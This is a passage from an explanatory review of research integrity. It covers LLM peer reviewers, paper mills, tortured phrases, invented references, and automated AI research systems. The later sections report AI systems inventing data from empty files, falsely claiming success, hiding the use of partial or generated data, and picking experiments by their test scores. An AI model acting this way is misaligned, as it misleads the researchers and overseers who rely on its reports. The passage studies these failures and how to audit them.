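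Harmless edits, however, changed the reviews considerably. Only 27% to 57% of the points overlapped between a review of the original paper and a review of a harmlessly edited copy. These AI reviewers therefore responded to the surface of the text but, as far as the test could show, not to whether its argument held.

Dycke and Gurevych tested LLMs that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. These are far weaker than the ones in Litvak's test, so the result should not be taken to describe current systems. Some of the errors were subtle, such as a claim to beat "all existing models" where the original said only that the method beat certain earlier ones. The annotators judged that about 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed on individual cases. Dycke and Gurevych did not give the same papers to human reviewers, who might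 have missed many of the errors too.

Newer LLMs explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, but the studies also measure different things. GPT-5.5 could list a planted error as one of 51 comments and still give the paper the score it would have received without the error. Litvak's count would record a success, while Dycke and Gurevych's test might record no effect. Litvak's count is the relevant measure for an editor who reads every comment, and Dycke and Gurevych's test is the relevant one for a conference that sorts submissions by AI score.

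Neither study varied the quality of the prose, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not plant errors, so whether polish hides flaws from AI reviewers is as open a question as it is for human ones. Testing it on AI reviewers would be much cheaper, though. Litvak paid 30 cents per review with GPT-5.5. At that price, the same experiment with sound and flawed versions of 500 papers, each polished and unpolished, would cost about $600 in reviews.

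## Fabricated papers and the language errors that used to expose them

The planted errors in Litvak's test and the medical trials were mistakes in reports of real research. Other papers describe research that nobody did, and for years strange English exposed some of them. LLMs write fluent English, so people trying to detect fabricated papers are losing that clue and have had to look for others.

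### How paper mills worked

Paper mills are companies that sell fake or low-quality papers to researchers who need publications. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, journals have published more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years, and the mills earn tens of millions of dollars a year. After buying its competitor Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspect papers and closed 19 journals within two years.

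Paper mills make money by working fast. They probably relied on templates in which only the specialist terms changed, and the resulting papers often had incorrect reagents, reused figures and sections that did not fit together. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) describes another method, in which a mill runs an existing paper through paraphrasing software so that the journal's plagiarism check does not recognise the text.

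### Tortured phrases

The paraphrasing software often replaced words one at a time and did not recognise technical terms. "Random forest", a standard machine learning method, became "irregular timberland", and "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor". In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave these expressions their name and suspected that authors were misusing tools for rewriting, translating or generating text. They searched an academic database for 30 such phrases and found the most matches in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021.

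Cabanac also built the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that searches the literature every day for known tortured phrases. The site's page for these phrases, IRIT's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector*, lists only articles with at least five of them or one obvious one, because an expression such as "enormous information" can be innocent. The listed articles are 3% of those with any match. Volunteers read them and report the bad ones on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research.

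The screener had flagged 1,823 papers for tortured phrases by October 2021 (*Decontamination of the scientific literature*, 2022). The total was 11,945 in 2023 (*Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, 2024) and more than 18,000 in February 2025 (*Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, 2025). Journals had retracted only 2,900 of those 18,000. These running totals grow whenever volunteers add phrases to the list or the screener reaches older papers, so they cannot show whether tortured phrases have become rarer since mills gained access to LLMs. That would take counts by year of publication with a fixed list of phrases.

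All of these papers had got past a journal's editors, and usually its reviewers. Tortured phrases mostly exposed fraud after publication, when volunteers searched for them with software. Some reviewers must have rejected manuscripts because of such phrases, but nobody has counted those rejections.

### Copying without leaving traces

Plagiarism software looks for strings of words that a manuscript shares with published text. Suppose a published paper contains the sentence "The random forest model predicted kidney disease from blood pressure and age." Software that replaces words one by one with synonyms might turn it into "The irregular timberland model anticipated kidney sickness from circulatory strain and age." This avoids the match but leaves phrases that no specialist would use. An LLM could write "Using only age and blood pressure, a random forest could predict who had kidney disease."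 This version keeps the technical terms and rearranges the rest, so plagiarism software would find little matching text and a specialist would find little odd wording.

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produce one manuscript by rewriting published papers based on NHANES, a large US government survey of health and nutrition. They told the models to change the sentences enough to avoid plagiarism checks. They also changed which survey participants each manuscript was said to cover and altered the numbers to fit, some with an LLM and some by hand. Each manuscript took about two hours.

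The plagiarism checker iThenticate matched 26%, 19% and 14% of the three texts to existing sources, excluding reference lists. No single source accounted for more than 5%, the level above which the team counted a match as a warning sign. The manuscripts also contained no tortured phrases. The test was small, and the team did not send the manuscripts to editors or reviewers. It shows that a person can get a copied paper past the software with an afternoon's work, but not how often such papers get published.

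*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which paraphrases by older LLMs already deceived both human readers and plagiarism software. Conferences have the same problem with authors who copy their own work. In November 2025, ICLR reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, which LLMs make easier to produce.

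### Formulaic papers from open health data

A paper mill can download real data instead of inventing them. NHANES is free and its latest round has over 700 variables, so an author can pair almost any of them with almost any disease. Someone who tests 100 irrelevant variables against depression, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, will find about five associations by chance and can write a paper about each.

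Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Twenty-eight of the papers were about depression, each linking it to a different factor or a slightly different version of one. After the team corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction counted only published tests.

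Maupin and colleagues looked for papers that repeated each other by studying the same factor and the same condition in the same national population. They found 411, of which 3 appeared in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled between 2022 and 2024. In one year, six papers linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. Authors often submitted such papers at nearly the same time, so some may not have known about the others. The repetition still misleads readers. Three of the papers linked vitamin D to depression, although a more careful analysis found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three papers were cited 30 times and the more careful analysis twice.

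The pattern extends beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers based on 36 health datasets and compared the counts with a forecast based on 2014–2022 data. Counts for nine datasets were clearly above the forecast, totalling 23,005 papers in 2025, about twice as many as expected. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of public health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

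None of these studies identified which papers an LLM had helped to write, or which came from paper mills. Suchak and colleagues' count had already jumped in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Ready-made code for extracting and analysing NHANES data is one possible cause. The three studies also share an author, Matt Spick of the University of Surrey, so they are not fully independent.

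The English in these papers may be good, and the data are real. Their weakness is in the choice of question and the missing correction, and this becomes obvious only when someone compares dozens of them. A reviewer with one manuscript cannot see the five similar ones at other journals. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have therefore stopped considering studies that rest on NHANES alone. The rule applies however well a paper is written, but it also excludes careful researchers who have only NHANES to work from.

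### Invented references

LLMs can produce plausible references to papers that do not exist. Such references are an attractive clue because checking one takes no knowledge of the field. Cabanac and colleagues had already found citations of non-existent papers in the suspicious articles of 2021.

ICLR (2026) used software to compare the references in its 19,525 submissions with bibliographic databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 submissions in all, but did not say how many were rejected for invented references.

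Reviewers for ACL, the leading conference on language technology, caught many invented references. But during the final checks before publication, the organisers found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work, and people confirmed each case. The conference rejected those papers, and its governing body later decided that the authors must resubmit them through the normal process.

Other researchers have searched published papers for fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered three conferences on language technology, *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) covered machine learning and computer security, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covered research on teaching computing. The largest search, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* and covered nearly 2.5 million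 biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

| Published papers | Papers with invented references | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | nearly 300, half of them at EMNLP 2025 | Sakai and colleagues |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | about 1 in 20 has at least two | Russinovich and colleagues |
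| Computing education, 2025–2026 | 14, with 30 invented references | *Testing Our Foundations* |
| Biomedicine, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | Retraction Watch |
| Biomedicine, first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | Retraction Watch |

The rise in fabricated references is clearer than how common they are, because each team counted differently. The biomedical audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which probably excluded many invented ones. It also did not estimate how many it missed, and it could not determine the cause, as Practical Neurology notes. Estimates disagree even for NeurIPS. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post, cites an analysis that found at least 53 affected papers from 2025, whereas an estimate of one in twenty would mean far more, since the conference has several thousand papers.

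The blog post also discusses what one invented reference proves about the rest of a paper. It shows that the authors did not check that reference, but not that they invented the experiment, because an LLM can corrupt a genuine reference while tidying a bibliography. Besançon, who hunts for fraudulent papers, used ChatGPT to format some of the references in the essay on tortured phrases. Still, an author who did not check the references may not have checked the results either. Conferences take that view, and so does arXiv, where authors who submit unchecked LLM output now face a year's suspension if the evidence is incontrovertible (CERN Courier, 2026).

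This clue may not stay useful for long. Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers for about four cents each and released their software. Journals can run it on every submission, but paper mills can also use it to find the clue and remove it before they submit.

### How an audit invented its own invented references

Software that searches for invented references can create the errors it reports. In January, İlter (2026) reported in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter checked the figure and withdrew it in a corrected version in November.

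The original program read citations from PDF files. PDF text often loses its spaces, so the program joined the identifiers of real papers to the words that followed, could not find the result and labelled the citation fabricated. It also treated fragments of tables as references and found no citations in 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it called phantoms was fabricated. Of these, 731 matched entries in the real bibliographies and the other 208 matched nothing.

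For the corrected version, İlter took the bibliographies from the papers' source files, had software look up each reference in several databases and reviewed the doubtful ones by hand. Only 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated, with a margin of error from 0.08% to 0.25%. Two papers contained 11 of the 13. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts on the doubtful references and only İlter reviewed them, so a few could be wrong, but far too few to raise the rate back to 17%.

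Nine of the 13 entries combined pieces of real publications. One gave the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, but invented the authors and altered the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier works would accept that entry. An automated comparison of author names exposed only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

The conferences' counts are more reliable than İlter's first figure because people confirmed each case. *Testing Our Foundations* showed the same need for checking in computing education, where it examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30. Figures from software alone deserve much less trust, and a journal that rejected papers based on them would mostly punish authors whose files were hard to read.

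### Tables whose numbers don't fit

A fabricated experiment also leaves traces in its results. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for these traces in tables from papers on language technology. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers with invented results, based on the abstracts of real papers, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers written by people.

Their idea is that an LLM can easily imitate the headings and labels of a results table, but not the irregular numbers that real measurements produce. They used a second language model to compute the perplexity of each table's text with the numbers hidden, and then of its digits alone. When the digits are harder to predict, the mismatch is:

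mismatch = log(1 + perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the text)

If the digits have a perplexity of 9 and the text 4, the mismatch is log 6, or about 1.8. If the digits have a perplexity of 5 instead, the mismatch is log 2, or about 0.7. Fabricated papers tended to have higher mismatches, with conventional headings around unusual numbers. Their numbers were also too tidy, with more repeated values, smoother progressions down the columns and fewer decimal places. The team trained a classifier on all these features.

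The classifier detected 93% of GPT-4o's fabrications at a cut-off that wrongly flagged about 5% of the human papers. Three doctoral students did only moderately better than guessing when they tried to separate 25 fabricated tables from 25 real ones.

The result did not carry over to GPT-5.2, a newer LLM but no longer the newest. At a cut-off with the same 5% false-positive rate, the classifier caught only 22% of the papers GPT-5.2 fabricated. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were such fabrications, it would flag about 11 of them along with 51 honest papers, so four out of five flags would be wrong.

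Huang and colleagues also did not test some cases that journals will encounter. All the fabricated papers were entirely machine-made, so the classifier might react to signs of LLM formatting, and they did not try it on genuine results that an LLM had put in a table. Nor did they test the kind of fraud that Maupin and colleagues imitated, in which someone starts from a real table and slightly changes the numbers. The method takes the median score of a paper's tables, so one invented table among several real ones could easily go undetected. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers people should examine. Most of these limits come from working with the manuscript alone, without the code or the raw data. The lack of code and data will matter even more for papers whose results came from an AI system.

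### Was bad English ever a fair test?

Science loses little when ordinary clumsy grammar disappears, because it mostly exposed only careless fraudsters and could count against honest authors. A chemist who leaves out "the" may have run a perfect experiment, while a paper mill that hired a good editor would not have been caught this way. Rough English may also have hurt honest second-language authors in review, although Politzer-Ahles and colleagues' evidence for that was inconclusive.

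Tortured phrases were a much fairer test than grammatical errors such as missing articles. Besançon points out that researchers who write in a second language know the standard terms of their field from the papers they read. An honest author who relied on a bad translation tool might still have produced one or two tortured phrases, but the screener usually flags a paper only if it contains at least five, and a person then reads it. "Irregular timberland" in place of "random forest" in a machine learning paper is therefore better evidence of a problem than a missing article.

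As the objection holds, these phrases caught only the careless, and probably few of them. The 18,000 papers with tortured phrases would make up less than 5% of the 400,000 suspected mill papers even if every one came from a mill. The list of phrases is also public, so a mill could have searched its manuscripts for them. The journal *Frontiers in Medicine* keeps its warning signs secret for this reason, according to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*.

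LLMs have therefore removed both an unfair clue and a fairly reliable one. This helps honest authors, but less so if journals replace the old clues with AI-text detectors, which can flag the same authors for using an LLM to polish their English.

### Do fluent fakes do better in review?

None of these studies compared how often fluent and clumsy fabricated papers pass peer review, or how long journals take to retract each kind. The claim that LLMs' fluent writing helps fabricated papers pass review is therefore an inference.

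The inference that fluent writing makes fabricated papers harder to detect is strongest after publication, because a screener that searches for tortured phrases cannot find a paper without any. It is weaker for peer review. A journal that accepted "flag to clamor" in place of "signal to noise" would presumably have accepted the correct term too, so fluency can only help a fabricated paper at journals that read carefully enough to have rejected the clumsy version. Those journals may also notice weak research in good prose.

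Existing records cannot easily settle the matter. Spick and colleagues' extra 11,577 papers could mean that journals accept a larger share of poor manuscripts, or that they accept the same share of many more. Records of retractions and rejections both leave out the papers nobody caught. A better comparison would start with papers that investigators exposed through evidence unrelated to language, such as reused images. Researchers could then rate the English in each paper and see whether the fluent ones had stayed in print longer.

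## Research carried out and written up by AI systems

An automated research system is an AI system that chooses a question, runs the experiments and writes the paper with little or no human help. Unlike a paper mill, which sells text about research that nobody did, it does run experiments. Its results may be sound, mistaken or invented, but its prose is fluent in every case. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah note in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) that papers from such systems, produced with varying amounts of human help, have already passed peer review at ICLR 2025 workshops and the main ACL 2025 conference.

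### From an idea to a finished paper

Most of these systems work in a similar order. One of the best documented is FARS, which the company Analemma built to do research on AI (Tang, Sun and colleagues, *FARS*, 2026). Its LLM agents read the literature, criticise each other's proposals and settle on a hypothesis. A planning agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of tasks: set up the software, run existing methods for comparison, run the main experiment, decide whether the evidence justifies continuing, then analyse the results. Other agents write and run the code. Finally, one agent works out which claims the results support, and another writes the paper.

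An error at any stage passes to the next. Suppose a system proposes adding a memory module to an existing model. The module doesn't fit, so the coding agent replaces the model, and the new model scores well. If the agent that writes the paper relies on the original proposal, the paper will describe the addition but report the replacement's score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a substitution in the records of The AI Scientist v2, an earlier automated system, and describe it in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*.

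No agent in this chain has to intend to deceive. A scientist who made the substitution would probably remember it while writing, but an LLM that writes the paper has only the information that earlier stages passed on. It can write a coherent account from a faulty record as easily as from a sound one.

### Choosing which ideas to test

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether LLMs can identify bad studies before they start, when stopping them wastes the least work. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and had an LLM extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. They called a proposal sound if ICLR's reviewers gave the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and weak if the average was 2 or lower. Twelve LLMs then judged the proposals.

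Under ordinary instructions, the LLMs approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. Sound proposals made up 58% of the test set and about 63% of the proposals the LLMs approved, so the filter achieved very little. When Ho and colleagues told them to assume a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong, the LLMs approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did best under the strict instructions, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones.

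ICLR's reviewers saw the whole paper, so the test would count a good plan as weak if it was carried out badly. An LLM that approved such a plan would have been right. To check, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The LLMs still approved 64.8% of those that the researchers considered unsound. Newer LLMs may do better, but a system that used the ones tested to screen its own ideas would have run most of the weak studies.

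### When the experiment does not work

Code often fails, and an automated system must then decide what to report. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of the first version of The AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues (2025). Of twelve proposed experiments, five failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The sample is small and the system dates from 2024. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that a different set of agents failed on three of four projects and sometimes declared success despite obvious failures.

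For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with column headings but no data. The only correct response was to stop and explain the problem. Seven LLMs tried each task with basic tools for running code and writing reports, and people judged the 231 results against checklists.

They found outright misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%) and poor methods without misconduct in another 43, so 34.2% of runs had some problem. That total combines deception with bad work that the LLM may have openly disclosed. It is also weak evidence about ordinary research, because every task was designed to trap the LLM.

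Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one of the 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 in 12. None of the LLMs tuned a method on the test data or reported only the flattering measures, both of which data science courses warn about. They did much worse when the right response was to stop.

In the three tasks with missing data, all seven LLMs made up data to analyse, and they differed mainly in whether they disclosed it. In one of these tasks, Claude opened the empty file, reported that it held 2,400 rows, gave the average vibration and temperature of machines that were not in the data, and recommended a maintenance schedule. In another kind of task, Kimi noticed a sudden jump in measurements of flame speed. It divided the data at the jump, described the two parts as different types of combustion and offered four physical explanations, without considering that the measurement might be wrong.

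When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the LLMs to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the LLMs made up data just as often. A researcher who tells an LLM to finish a report no matter what is therefore more likely to get one that doesn't disclose made-up data.

Luo and colleagues saw similar substitutions when they gave complete systems a task that was possible. They invented a puzzle in which a program had to learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of symbols, then flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of at least 97% in four of 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data it was given or had generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

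Another fault was that The AI Scientist v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, could see test scores while choosing which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers reserve test data for a final check, because if someone tries many methods on it and reports the best, that method may have won by luck. Luo and colleagues gave both systems five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate that had done worst in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal.

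### What reviewers found in 166 papers

These tests used tasks designed to expose failures, whereas FARS ran unattended for 417 hours in early 2026 and wrote 166 papers, at about $1,120 each. Analemma published all the papers without selecting the best, along with their research artifacts (code, data, logs and raw outputs). Fifty-five volunteers then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, with instructions to check the claims against the artifacts.

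The papers' average overall rating was 3.17 out of 10, where 6 meant acceptance. On four-point scales, they averaged 2.00 for contribution and scored slightly higher for presentation (2.46) than for soundness (2.15). The overall rating correlated more strongly with contribution (0.74) and soundness (0.65) than with presentation (0.45), so these reviewers were probably not judging mainly by the prose. Sixteen papers reached an average of 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer.

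Tang and colleagues had an LLM sort the reviewers' comments on integrity into categories:

| Problem | Reviews that mention it | Reviews that also recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
| Internal inconsistencies | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Invented methods or comparisons | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| Invented references | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |

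These are shares of reviews, not papers, so 7.4% doesn't mean that FARS fabricated results in 7.4% of its papers. A fabrication noticed by three reviewers would count three times, and one that every reviewer missed would not count at all. The available per-paper figure covers integrity violations of any kind, which reviewers recorded in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%).

Even with the artifacts, reviewers often disagreed about these violations or overlooked them. Forty-seven reviews recorded a violation in those 39 papers, so at least 31 of the papers had only one reviewer who recorded one. Some of these papers had only one reviewer, but one paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4 although one of its three reviewers had raised integrity concerns about its artifacts.

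FARS also links each central claim to supporting experiments before it drafts a paper, and afterwards it checks the paper's numbers against the source files. Reviewers still found contradictory figures and results that they could not trace.

Analemma organised the evaluation of its own system, and two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the report. Volunteers chose which papers to review and were told not to penalise short ones. These features would, if anything, make the scores too generous, so the weak results are more believable than the strong ones.

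Tang and colleagues also had an AI reviewer score the FARS papers. Its average score was 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers, but it put fewer papers at or above the acceptance threshold than they did. Liu and colleagues cite other research in which AI reviewers accepted AI-fabricated papers at high rates.

### The manuscript and the records behind it

Ordinary reviewers would have had only the manuscripts. To measure how much the artifacts help, Luo and colleagues had an LLM audit the same projects with and without the artifacts. For each of four faults, they used 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They told the LLM which fault to look for and how to recognise it.

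The LLM was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, compared with 50% for guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the code and logs. Liu and colleagues quote figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from a 2026 version of the study.

The result for the paper alone matters more here. A system that runs 20 experiments and reports only the best can write the same paper as a system that ran one. Careful reading cannot distinguish them, because the text leaves out the other experiments. The same is true of papers by human authors, but people work more slowly and have fewer chances to pick a lucky result.

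Some faults are visible in a manuscript, such as two numbers that contradict each other. GPT-5.5 found most of Litvak's planted errors from the papers alone. Luo and colleagues used a small LLM from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as their auditor and did not test human auditors. A better auditor might do somewhat better than chance, but could not recover information missing from the manuscript.

The overall accuracy also combines faults that the systems committed on their own with faults that the researchers inserted. The systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused a measure of performance, so Luo and colleagues planted examples by hand:

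| Fault | Origin | Paper alone | Paper, code and logs | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | mostly natural | 57.5% | 72.5% | 15.0 |
| Reporting the best test result | mostly natural | 53.5% | 70.0% | 16.5 |
| Misusing a measure | planted | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24.5 |
| Training on test data | planted | 45.5% | 80.0% | 34.5 |

The artifacts helped almost twice as much with the planted faults as with the natural ones. One likely reason is how the researchers planted them. To simulate training on test data, for example, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, it contained no trace of the fault, so an auditor with only the paper could only guess. An auditor with the code could look directly at what the researchers had changed. The fairer comparison is for natural faults, at about 56% with the paper alone and 71% with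 the paper and all the artifacts. The artifacts still help there, but less than in the overall figures.

A journal also could not rely on this auditor alone to reject papers, though the audit could help a person decide where to look. Even with the artifacts, it flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, it would catch about 78 and wrongly flag 270 others, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

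### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

If reviewers see only the manuscript, authors do better by improving the manuscript than by improving the research. Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what happens when reviewers also adapt. In the model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, designed to please reviewers, and exploratory research, which takes more resources and is riskier. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check.

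The model assumes that people gradually switch to whatever pays better. It also assumes that proxy assessment favours acceptance-oriented papers, and that such papers add to reviewers' workload, which makes shortcuts more tempting. In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, an acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one costs 0.2. Subtracting the cost from the chance of acceptance gives the author's expected gain:

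| Type of research | All reviewers careful | All reviewers use proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Authors gain more from exploratory than from acceptance-oriented research as long as fewer than 25% of reviews use proxies. Reviewers prefer careful assessment to proxies as long as fewer than half of authors are acceptance-oriented. The same rules therefore have two stable outcomes. A community that starts with careful reviewers and exploratory authors stays that way, while one that starts with enough proxy-based reviews and acceptance-oriented authors ends up with only those. Journals accept 65% of papers in both cases. But if a published acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much to science as an exploratory one, the total value is 40% lower in the second case, and publication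 counts don't show the difference.

Automated research makes papers easier to produce. If authors can produce two acceptance-oriented papers for every exploratory one, they gain 0.70 from the two acceptance-oriented papers and 0.45 from the exploratory one, even when every reviewer is careful, so careful reviewing alone no longer protects exploratory research.

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real field. The conclusion that science loses depends on the assumed value of 0.6. When Liu and colleagues raise it to 1.2, authors and reviewers behave as before, but science gains. Journals can also keep heavier workloads from leading to shortcuts by recruiting more reviewers, much as *Organization Science* doubled its senior editors. That journal still rejects heavily AI-written papers more often than other papers, which suggests that its editors have not come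 to reward presentation.

Escaping the bad outcome would be expensive. In the example, a journal would have to pay for careful audits of more than 75% of submissions, so that fewer than a quarter were judged by proxies even if every volunteer took shortcuts. Paying volunteers enough to review carefully would also work. Either measure could end once enough authors and reviewers had changed their habits.

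### Checks that do not depend on the prose

A reproducibility audit runs a paper's code and compares the output with the published results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of all 133 experimental tables and figures in 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Authors filled in a checklist explaining how to reproduce each result. AI agents then tried to reproduce the results, and people decided which problems to raise with the authors.

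The audit led to 20 requests about ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. The others involved errors in the code, failed runs, missing data and differences between the code and the paper. All ten teams updated their code, and two revised their manuscripts. The organisers closed all 20 requests, though in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

The main constraint was computing time. The agents had at most 30 minutes for each table or figure, and they could not attempt a full reproduction of 68 of the 133 within the available time and resources. Whether the code ran was also a poor guide to whether a result was sound. Three of the 48 results for which it ran still needed correction, and most of the 85 failures had an acceptable explanation, such as private data or an experiment that takes days.

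The agents made mistakes as well. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on the same 39 results, the agents asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 of them. In one paper, the agents reported that code was missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the files. Dong and colleagues also mention a larger project at ICML 2026. Its organisers claimed that a paper was wrong, then withdrew the claim after discovering that they had compared running times in different units.

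The authors' checklists saved time but also influenced the audit's findings. With a blank checklist, the agents asked for action on 72% of results, compared with 58% when the authors had filled it in. Most of that difference may be legitimate, since authors can explain a limitation that looks like an error. But for one table, all three agents with a completed checklist followed the authors' instructions and used saved results. An agent without those instructions traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An author could use the checklist to steer agents away from a flaw.

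Another kind of check requires records that link each claim to its source, code and experiment. Wang and colleagues built XCIENTIST, a system that keeps such links throughout a project, and compared it with three other automated systems on three research problems. For each system's claims, they checked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code matched the description and whether the experiments supported the conclusion.

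Across the three other systems, the checks confirmed a mismatch in 14 of 344 cases (4%), and 172 cases (half) could not be verified. For XCIENTIST, they confirmed a mismatch in 3 of 362 cases (1%), and 26 (7%) could not be verified. Better records mostly made claims checkable, and the evidence that they made claims more accurate is much weaker. Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues audited their own system. They also could not always tell which component of a method had produced an improvement, because the necessary comparisons had never been run.

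*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a separate study by an independent researcher, found a more basic limit to such records. In preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and rules fixed in advance, Dong inserted one fault into a copy of each of 74 correct scientific calculations. Each calculation had its code, log, results file and report. In 49 copies the records disagreed, for example because a number in the report differed from the log. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, results file and report.

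A simple program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 of the inconsistent reports but none of the 25 consistent fabrications. An LLM from a different company than the model that wrote the code caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. These were short calculations, and the LLM could not have worked out the result of a week of training this way. Rerunning the code also exposes such fabrications, but it takes computing time that the STAI-X audit did not have.

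The LLM also flagged 12 of the 74 sound reports. Dong read all 12 flags and found that eight identified real mistakes in how the test materials had been prepared, while four were wrong. In a related test on scientific code, the LLM flagged 88% of the faulty programs but also 69% of the correct ones, partly because the task description covered a whole problem when each program solved only one step. With clearer instructions, it flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones. An auditor's error rate therefore depends on how precisely its instructions describe what the work was meant to do.

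Research groups can also keep these records for their own AI-assisted work. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe a laboratory that stores every version of its files, tracks the origin of each number and uses scripts instead of manual typing to insert results into the manuscript. In one project, the group chose a test in advance and set a rule for what to do if it failed. The test failed, and the group withdrew the planned claim and stopped work to revise the plan. The rules went through seven rounds of review before the official observation period could begin. Zhou and Yu had no comparison group, many of their planned measurements are missing, and their records don't capture text that someone pastes directly into an outside LLM.
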